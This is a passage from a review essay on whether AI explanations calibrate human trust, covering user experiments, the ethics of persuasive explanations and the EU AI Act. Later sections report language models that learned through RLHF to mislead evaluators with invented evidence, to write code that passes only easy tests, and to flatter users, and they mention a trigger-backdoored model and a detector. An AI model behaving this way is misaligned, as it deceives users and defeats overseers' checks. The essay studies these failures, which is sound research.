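Developers could also prepare people before they see any explanations, for instance by telling them where a program fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the United Kingdom and a program that looks for melanoma. For each of 15 skin lesions, everyone saw a panel with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar that type of image was to the program, and a heat map. Because the panel's format stayed the same, the experiment tested the effect of the introduction people received, not the explanations.

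The shortest of the five introductions had no examples. Others showed predictions the program made with high confidence, predictions it made with low confidence, or one of each. The fullest also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's output. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the program's actual performance.

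Only the introduction that disclosed this weakness made a reliable difference, and only to the ratings people gave case by case. A long trust questionnaire at the end showed no effect after the researchers allowed for differences between participants. Surprisingly, people who had learned of the weakness rated their trust higher, at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who got the shortest introduction. Hearing about a fault may have made the developers seem honest, or the examples may have made the panel easier to follow. The difference was clear only in comparison with the shortest introduction, not with the version that had the same kinds of examples and no warning, so the effect might come from the amount of information rather than the warning.

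Participants saw one of five sets of lesions, and the program did better on some sets than on others. Which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while the introductions explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter far more than what they learn beforehand.

The measure of calibration exaggerates this contrast. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70, whatever cases they see. Their ratings would be off by 10 points if the program is right on 60% of their set, and by 20 points if it is right on 90%. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though the cases had not affected anyone's trust. In the trust ratings themselves, the sets accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added a nearly equal 5.4%.

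Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which diagnoses were right. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers described earlier, people who received feedback after every round learned to interpret even badly calibrated confidence figures. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that most research on people working with AI gives them too little chance to learn this way. Experiments might find more benefit from explanations if participants could find out when a convincing explanation was wrong.

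### Choosing what trust should match

Ventura and colleagues used six different benchmarks for the program's actual performance. The choice of benchmark can determine whether a user appears to trust the program too much or too little. Suppose a participant sees 15 lesions, six of which are melanomas. The program catches three of the melanomas and raises one false alarm, so it is right about 73% of the lesions. In an earlier test on thousands of photographs, it was right 90% of the time. If she rates her trust at 73 out of 100, her rating matches the program's accuracy on the lesions she saw, but it is too low compared with the earlier test and too high compared with the 50% of melanomas the program caught.

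| Benchmark | Program's score | Her rating of 73 is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the earlier test | 90% | 17 points too low |
| Accuracy on her 15 cases | 73% | Exactly right |
| Precision on her cases (share of melanoma diagnoses that were right) | 75% | 2 points too low |
| Recall on her cases (share of melanomas caught) | 50% | 23 points too high |
| F1 on her cases (precision and recall combined) | 60% | 13 points too high |

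In the experiment, people's average case-by-case trust did not differ significantly from the program's accuracy on the cases they saw. The researchers caution that this may be a coincidence, and a rating compared with six benchmarks is quite likely to match one of them.

The right benchmark depends on the contract, meaning what the participant counts on the program to do. It is recall if she counts on the program not to miss melanomas, and accuracy if she counts on it to be right about most lesions. Judged by recall, she trusts it far too much. Researchers therefore need to tell participants what to trust the program to do, and choose the benchmark before seeing the results.

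A contract doesn't determine which cases to count. A program that is right 90% of the time will, by chance, get 11 or fewer out of 15 cases right about once in 18 tries. A participant who knows about the earlier test would overreact if she lowered her trust all the way to match her own 15 cases. But if her patients differ from those in the test, her own cases may be the better guide.

Moral verdicts have no agreed correct answers, so Park and colleagues expected trust to follow the soundness of the reasoning. Kim and colleagues could judge trust by whether the model's answers were correct. These standards can conflict, because a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. A reader who notices the bad reasoning and trusts the model less is well calibrated by the first standard but may be badly calibrated by the second.

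### Explanations that people can check

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from *AI, Take the Wheel*, in which 23 experienced quiz players competed in 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents built by different developers. For the questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw two agents' answers with confidence figures and explanations before giving a final answer.

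The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When only one agent was right, they picked its answer 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% in later ones.

Players were more likely to drop a wrong answer when an explanation pointed to specific clues in the question. But explanations were not assigned to questions at random, so better agents may have both cited clues more often and been right more often. Explanations also contributed little to the teams' success. One of the researchers, who watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers, found that teams cited an explanation in 4.4% of decisions and agreement between the agents in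 54.8%.

The researchers also compared the features that made players choose an explanation with those that accompanied right answers. Players preferred explanations that quoted the question or used similar words. Right answers tended to come with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. The use of evidence from the question was the only leading feature on both lists.

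Readers can check a clue in a quiz question, a link to a census page or a path through a maze without relying on the system's word. If the output is wrong, they will usually find that the clue doesn't fit, the page gives a different number, or the path runs into a wall. ChatGPT's paragraphs in favour of wrong answers had no such fault unless they contradicted themselves, so they persuaded people as well as its paragraphs in favour of right answers did.

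Heat maps are usually hard to check, even for experts. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. Clinicians who saw diagnoses and explanations from a deliberately biased program were 9.1 percentage points less accurate than clinicians without the program. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, who published the trial in 2023, also reported that accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the biased program gave no explanations. The program therefore reduced accuracy even without explanations, and adding them prevented little of the loss.

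Afroogh and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining complex systems after the fact, and should have experts verify the outputs instead. The experiments partly support this, since they give little reason to expect a heat map or a fluent paragraph to improve calibration. But a source that readers can open also lets them check the specific output in front of them, which no earlier certification covers.

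An explanation that is easy to check helps only people who check it, and more than half of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source. Readers also need enough knowledge to understand what they find. The sources themselves must be accurate and independent of the system. If a model cites a page that contains the same mistake as its answer, opening the link will make the reader more confident in the error.

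### Making people judge first

If people don't study explanations closely, designers can make it harder for them to accept a program's suggestion without thinking. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing. In one, people made their own decision before they saw the suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they requested it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

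However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. This is direct evidence against judging explanations by approval, since a developer who went by the ratings would have dropped those designs. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the designs than people who don't.

Judging first may also make people reject correct suggestions. In the quiz matches, when the players' own answer was wrong and one of the two agents agreed with it, the players failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Every team answered first on every question, so the matches can't show whether answering first helped or hurt overall.

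Having people make their own judgment first is not enough to make an explanation useful. The clinicians in the first melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues did so, yet the explanations raised their trust without clearly improving their accuracy. Forcing people to think gives them a reason to look at an explanation, but the explanation must also contain information that would reveal a mistake.

### Whether trust can serve as a criterion

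Researchers can't judge an explanation by its effect on calibration unless they can measure trust, and the usual ratings measure it poorly. Ventura and colleagues asked people to rate, for each lesson, how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so these participants hardly distinguished trust from perceived trustworthiness, although the two concepts are distinct.

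Some of the overlap may arise because people moved three similar sliders one after another. But the overlap is also another reason to ask people how often they think the system is right, since a trust rating may reflect little more than that estimate.

Estimates of accuracy leave out willingness to take a risk, the other part of trust. To measure that, researchers need to watch what people do, which can also be difficult. In the tweet experiment, a good program made so few mistakes that the researchers could barely measure how people responded to them. An experimenter can include more mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did, but then the system is less reliable than the ones people use every day. Acceptance rates also depend on how hard the questions are. Without any explanation, Kim and colleagues' participants were worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and easier questions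 would have changed that.

These are further reasons to compare explanations within one experiment rather than across several. If two groups see the same outputs with different explanations, and one group accepts fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones, its explanation has helped. This comparison requires neither an agreed definition of trust nor a trust questionnaire. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the sources helped in this way and the paragraphs of explanation did not.

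## Ethical risks of designing explanations to win trust

Many explanations raise trust without helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones. A company can therefore win customers' trust in its system with an explanation that doesn't help them, or even misleads them. Whether this wrongs anyone depends partly on what the company knew and who is harmed by the system's mistakes.

Deceiving someone means trying to give them a false belief. Manipulating someone means influencing them in a way that bypasses their judgment, for example by exploiting a habit they would be embarrassed to notice. Being reckless means knowingly taking a serious risk of misleading people without good enough reason. Philosophers disagree about the details of all three definitions, and a single act can fit more than one.

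### Four cases

Suppose a company sells courts a bail program that relies on race, but tells judges that it relies on defendants' court records. The bail study by Lakkaraju and Bastani suggests that this deception would often succeed, since most of the law students who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the program. The deception wrongs the judges, who have to answer for decisions they could not properly assess. It harms the defendants more, since they may go to jail because of an explanation they never saw.

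Now suppose that the program uses both court records and race, but the company tells judges that it considers "factors such as previous failures to appear in court". The statement is true, but the company worded it so that judges would conclude that race plays no part. This is also deception, even though the judges draw the false conclusion themselves. An explanation can leave out some factors without being deceptive, but omitting a factor because the reader would object to it is deception. The harm is the same as in the first case, but the deception is harder to prove because the company can always claim that it was keeping the explanation short.

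The third company has a melanoma program that performed very well in trials, but clinicians rarely use it. When the company adds the sentence "This diagnosis best fits the features of the lesion" below each diagnosis, clinicians use the program more. This is an empty, or placebic, explanation. It may not give clinicians any false belief about the program's accuracy, so the main ethical objection is that the company has manipulated them by exploiting a tendency to accept anything that looks like a reason. Patients benefit, at least at first. The company still wrongs the clinicians, though not badly, by steering them instead of giving them grounds for a decision that is theirs to make.

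In the last case, a designer adds an accurate heat map to the melanoma program. In tests she has seen, clinicians who found a real sign of melanoma inside the red patch assumed that the program had responded to that sign. She still releases the heat map without a warning. This is reckless, even though she isn't trying to give anyone a false belief. If she decides against a warning because the misreading helps sales, she comes very close to deception, since her plan now depends on the false belief. Patients are harmed when they receive wrong diagnoses that a more cautious clinician would have questioned.

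In all four cases, someone other than the reader of the explanation has the most to lose. A clinician could agree in advance to some harmless persuasion, much as people set their watches five minutes fast, but she has no authority to agree to it on behalf of her patients.

### Deliberate tricks and accidental traps

In web design, dark patterns are interfaces that purposely trick users for someone else's benefit. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes what five known kinds would look like in an explanation.

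| Kind of dark pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Nagging | A route planner asks to choose the route itself and offers the answers "OK" and "Not now", but never "No" |
| Obstruction | An explanation is so long and technical that people give up and accept the output |
| Sneaking | A shop explains a recommendation by displaying more products that it wants to sell |
| Interface interference | A countdown on a price starts as soon as the customer opens the explanation |
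| Forced action | A shop reveals why it recommended a product only after the customer has ordered it |

The "factors such as" wording in the second bail case also comes from them, and they treat it as a form of obstruction. They point out that a system with many inputs has to rank them by some measure of importance, and that a company can choose a ranking that leaves sensitive inputs, such as family status, off the list.

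Several of these tricks keep people from reading explanations at all, which can also mislead them. Chromik and colleagues suggest that people who know the law requires explanations of automated decisions may conclude that no algorithm was involved if they can't find an explanation buried in a settings menu. These examples are thought experiments, so they don't show how common such tricks are. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes a more personalized version, in which a company combines explanations with data about a user's psychological biases to encourage trust that the system doesn't deserve.

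Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends it. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) call these cases pitfalls and describe one that surprised their own team. Participants watched videos of three robots carrying food to stranded space explorers across a field of rolling boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but explained their actions differently. One gave reasons in plain language, one used plain language without reasons, and one displayed only numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each available action was, but the researchers did not tell participants this or which number belonged to which action.

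People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. Those with a background associated mathematics with logical thinking. They rated the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent, although they found it the hardest to understand. Many also expected to use the numbers later to correct the robot's errors, although they could not have learned from them why it chose one action over another. Those without a background thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it.

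Ehsan and Riedl don't think good intentions excuse designers, who have a duty to look for such effects. They also note that anyone can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by creating it on purpose. What a designer knows therefore matters morally. The first team to show people unlabelled numbers could not have predicted the result, but a company that has read the study and still displays them is in the same position as the designer who knows that clinicians misread her heat map.

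### When persuasion might save lives

The empty sentence under the melanoma diagnoses can be seriously defended. In the earlier figures, clinicians miss 20% of melanomas alone and 12% with the program's help, but they use it for only a quarter of their patients. At those rates, a hospital that sees 1,000 melanomas a year would miss 180. If the sentence persuaded clinicians to use the program for every patient, the hospital would miss 120. It is hard to justify missing the other 60 out of respect for doctors' judgment.

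But the sentence would be the same even if the program stopped working properly. Suppose a new camera makes the program so unreliable that clinicians who use it miss 30% of melanomas, but they keep using it as often as before.

| | Program used for a quarter of patients | Program used for all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Missed per year while the program works well | 180 | 120 |
| Missed per year after the fault | 225 | 300 |

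Persuasion prevents 60 misses a year while the program works but causes 75 a year after the fault, so a fault that went unnoticed for just under ten months would cancel the benefit of a good year. But if the hospital tested the program every month, persuasion would cause only about six extra misses before someone found the fault, and it would still have saved lives overall. The defence of persuasion is therefore strongest where someone else checks the program and clinicians don't need to.

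Even in that case, the hospital has more honest options. It can show clinicians the trial results. If the results don't persuade them, just as accurate probabilities didn't persuade participants in the rain and loan experiments, it can openly require clinicians to consult the program for every mole. That rule would prevent the same 60 misses, and clinicians could argue against it. Empty explanations are justified, at most, when the stakes are high and neither evidence nor an open rule would work.

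The company selling a system usually decides whether it is good enough to justify explanations designed to win trust, and that company has the strongest motive to conclude that it is. The practice could also harm honest explanations. If clinicians discovered that one program's explanations did not reflect how it reached its results, they would have grounds to doubt those of other programs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists reduced adoption among the harms of badly designed explanations, along with wrong decisions and manipulation.

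### Telling users how the designer chose the explanation

A practical way to tell whether an explanation helps users or merely persuades them is to ask whether they would still trust the system if they knew how the designer chose the explanation.

| Explanation | What the designer would have to admit | What would happen to the trust |
|---|---|---|
| False account of a bad bail program | "We didn't mention race because you would have rejected the program" | It would collapse |
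| True but selected account of a bad bail program | "We listed the factors you would like and left out the one you wouldn't" | It would collapse |
| Empty sentence under a good program's diagnoses | "The sentence contains no information, but people accept more diagnoses when they see it" | The extra trust would go, and trust based on the trials would remain |
| Accurate heat map that clinicians over-read | "The map shows where the program found its evidence, but not what the evidence was" | It would fall to a more suitable level, and the map would still be useful |

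The designer can fix the heat map just by printing the admission on the screen. The other three explanations would no longer win trust if the designer did the same for them.

The adjusted probabilities in the experiments by Nizri and colleagues are harder to classify. A displayed 90%, for example, may be meant to feel like 80%, so the figure is false but is intended to give people an accurate impression. If the program's makers explained this, users would mentally convert the 90% back to 80% and then underestimate it again, so the adjustment fails the test although its aim is honest. It also harms anyone who takes the figure literally, such as a loan officer who enters it in a spreadsheet.

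Testing whether users still trust a system after learning how the designer chose its explanation has a weakness, because an admission can itself win trust, as it may have done in the melanoma experiment by Ventura and colleagues. Trust that survives disclosure may therefore still be too high, and researchers need to check it against the system's performance. A loss of trust after disclosure is more informative. Researchers could run the test as an experiment by making the disclosure to only half of the users and comparing how often each half accepts wrong outputs.

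### Why sellers aim for trust

Chromik and colleagues think that companies may see no point in paying for explanations unless these increase revenue, and that an honest account of a system can damage a company's reputation or help its competitors. The way customers buy software makes this worse. A hospital can find out in a one-hour demonstration whether its staff like an explanation, but it needs a trial with known diagnoses to find out whether the explanation helps them catch errors. If hospitals choose based on demonstrations, a company that spends its money on making explanations appealing will do better than one that spends it on making them accurate.

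With language models, this pressure can arise without anyone planning it. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes give high ratings to answers that are persuasive but wrong, the training will reward such answers. Approval then shapes the explanations the model writes, in addition to being a poor way to judge them afterwards.

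### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They then paid people to judge each model's outputs from before and after the RLHF training, with a bonus for judging correctly. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

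For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because they had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in how often people approved outputs | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
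|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after training in every row, although the models were hardly more accurate. The last two columns cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there isn't due to a change in which problems it failed.

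People's comments help explain the result. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had visible flaws, such as favouring one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case the model made up economic statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so people had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

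### What researchers have found since

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious flaws in the set-up. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models never received the passages. Since the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models had no way to score answers for correctness, the model could only learn to sound convincing. When the researchers repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

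Of the three experiments, they then repeated the one with the general reward model, using a newer model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but the conflict was still absent, so the original result depended on the older model as well as the shortened passages. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model. In a longer version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if similar flaws accounted for most of the effect in the programming task.

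In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read long documents. They still maintain that nobody intended the model to mislead, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

The critics are right that the figures for the question task are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The experiment still shows what can happen when whoever gives the rewards can't check the answers. No competent developer would set up a reading test that way, but users who rate an explanation of a diagnosis usually have no way to check whether it is right.

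The critics also distinguish ratings by paid annotators from ratings by users, and they accept that training on users' feedback has already made real products misleading. One likely example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

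In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an imaginary shop to study the effects of training for user satisfaction. A customer asks for a product with a certain feature and can see only the prices. The assistant may know that the cheapest product has the feature, know that it doesn't, or have no information about it. Before training, a small model claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it didn't, and in 20.9% of those where the model had no information. After training, it did so in 67.9% and 84.5% of these cases, respectively.

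The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to different answers on a multiple-choice question. They concluded that training had made the model less committed to reporting the facts, more than it had confused the model about them. The training also produced more true but misleading statements. In their example, an assistant says "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" but leaves out the high risks. Such a statement misleads in the same way as a selected explanation, although no designer selected what it includes. The developers did choose the training target, however, and those who train on satisfaction alone can no longer say that the result is unforeseeable.

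### Explanations that argue for falsehoods

A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can do more damage than the wrong answer alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 589 people 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated how true each statement was from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only verdicts of "true" or "false", and others saw explanations. Both groups received honest feedback on some statements and deceptive feedback on others.

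Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than wrong verdicts without explanations did. They also changed people's minds more than honest explanations did, possibly because honest feedback often confirms what people already think and so leaves less room for their ratings to move. The comparison with unexplained verdicts is more troubling for anyone who regards explanations as a protection against error, because here the explanations made the errors more harmful.

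Participants who tended to think carefully or who trusted AI less were not reliably protected from false explanations. Participants found explanations less credible when the reasons failed to support the conclusion. This agrees with the experiments in which readers caught contradictions, and it suggests the same limit, which is that readers can't detect a false explanation with sound logic unless they know the facts.

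These explanations were about the world rather than how the system reached its verdict. The distinction matters to researchers, but probably not to someone reading a chatbot's answer about a symptom.

### Ethics washing and blame

Ethics washing means using the appearance of ethical care to avoid the work of acting ethically. Explanations suit this purpose because they are easy to display. A hospital can show a heat map to journalists, patients and regulators far more easily than it can show that it tested the program on every skin colour. Some ethicists distrust talk of "trustworthy AI" for this reason, and others warn that explanations can hide a badly trained or biased system. Laws that require explanations don't necessarily help. Chromik and colleagues predict that a bare legal duty to explain could produce the equivalent of cookie notices, which satisfy the rules but wear people down.

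An explanation can also shift blame from the company to the user. Suppose a clinician accepts a program's wrong diagnosis, and a patient's melanoma goes untreated. The company points out that the screen displayed a heat map and that the final decision was hers, and the hospital agrees that she "had an explanation". Without the heat map, she could have replied that nobody had given her a way to check the program.

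The company's argument is fair only if the explanation would have revealed the error to a competent clinician. Researchers can measure this. In the first melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians who saw explanations still agreed with the program in about two thirds of the cases where it was wrong. When most trained people miss an error under the same conditions, it makes little sense to call one of them careless. A company that wants to rely on this argument should first have to show in a trial that its explanations help clinicians reject wrong diagnoses.

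### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with these problems in four articles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its duties.

| Article | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 5, manipulation | Nobody may sell or use AI that distorts people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, where significant harm is likely | Since 2 February 2025 |
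| 13, transparency | Providers of high-risk systems must make them clear enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and must disclose their accuracy and known risks | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| 14, human oversight | The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, overrule it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much | Same dates as Article 13 |
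| 86, right to explanation | People seriously affected by certain decisions can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently since 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the amended *Article 113*. According to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2027 date covers uses such as credit scoring and law enforcement, while the 2028 date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bail program would therefore normally fall under the 2027 date and a melanoma program under the 2028 date. Authorities could begin enforcing the ban on manipulation on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

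Article 5 covers harm to others as well as to the person whose behaviour the system distorts, so it can protect a defendant when the company has deceived the judge. The false account of the bail program is the most likely breach, and the selected account could be one too if a court were convinced that the omission was deliberate. The other two cases probably fall outside the ban. An empty sentence under a good program's diagnoses is unlikely to cause significant harm while the program works, and the designer of the heat map isn't using a purposefully deceptive technique. Articles 13 and 14 fit her case better because they require systems that people can interpret properly and use without relying on them too much, but neither will apply to her melanoma program before August 2028.

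Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so it should have applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The right also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, as agentliability-eu's online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, whereas the equivalent rule in data protection law covers only fully automated ones. The difference matters for bail and credit, where a human usually signs the decision. But Article 86 applies only to a list of uses that leaves out most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. A patient whose melanoma was missed would generally have to rely on other laws.

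None of the four articles sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful or helps people spot errors. Courts and standards bodies will have to decide what "clear and meaningful" requires. If they judge explanations by whether recipients say they are satisfied, the empty ones would pass.

### Safeguards and their limits

Designers can start by disclosing what the system and its explanation can't do. Ehsan and Riedl recommend "seamful design", which deliberately shows users some of a system's imperfections to make them stop and think. One of their examples is an explanation that prompts users to consider what the system would have done with different inputs. They also suggest training designers and users to recognise pitfalls, but admit that nobody yet knows how to assess whether this works.

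A clinician can act on a warning such as "This program is less reliable on the soles of the feet" but not on "AI can make mistakes," though the latter may protect the company in court. Because disclosing a weakness can raise trust, a company might disclose a minor one to seem candid about everything else.

Another safeguard is to let people compare several explanations of the same system. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that quite different explanations can match a system's outputs equally well. If one explanation of a bail program mentions race and another doesn't, a judge has good reason to ask more questions. Most of the small group of law students who could explore several explanations were not misled. But comparison takes time that a busy court or clinic may not have. It also offers no protection if the company writes every explanation and leaves race out of all of them, so someone independent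 of the company needs to choose the questions.

The most direct safeguard is for outsiders to run the comparison Miller recommends. They would use the company's own explanation method on a sound program and on a deliberately damaged copy, then check whether clinicians trust the damaged copy less. Lukassen and colleagues did something similar when they fed distorted inputs to their electricity forecaster, and only then did the failures behind its fluent explanations become obvious.

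To run such tests, outsiders need access that companies may refuse, and a company that knows which faults the testers use can prepare for those alone. Deliberate faults may also differfrom those that develop by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a kind of detector that reads a language model's internal activity. Other researchers had used it to catch a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions, and it had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. It did little better than guessing on the programming model that had learned through RLHF to produce convincing wrong programs. Testers should therefore also use faults that hospitals, courts and banks have found in real systems, which is possible only if those institutions record and share their failures.
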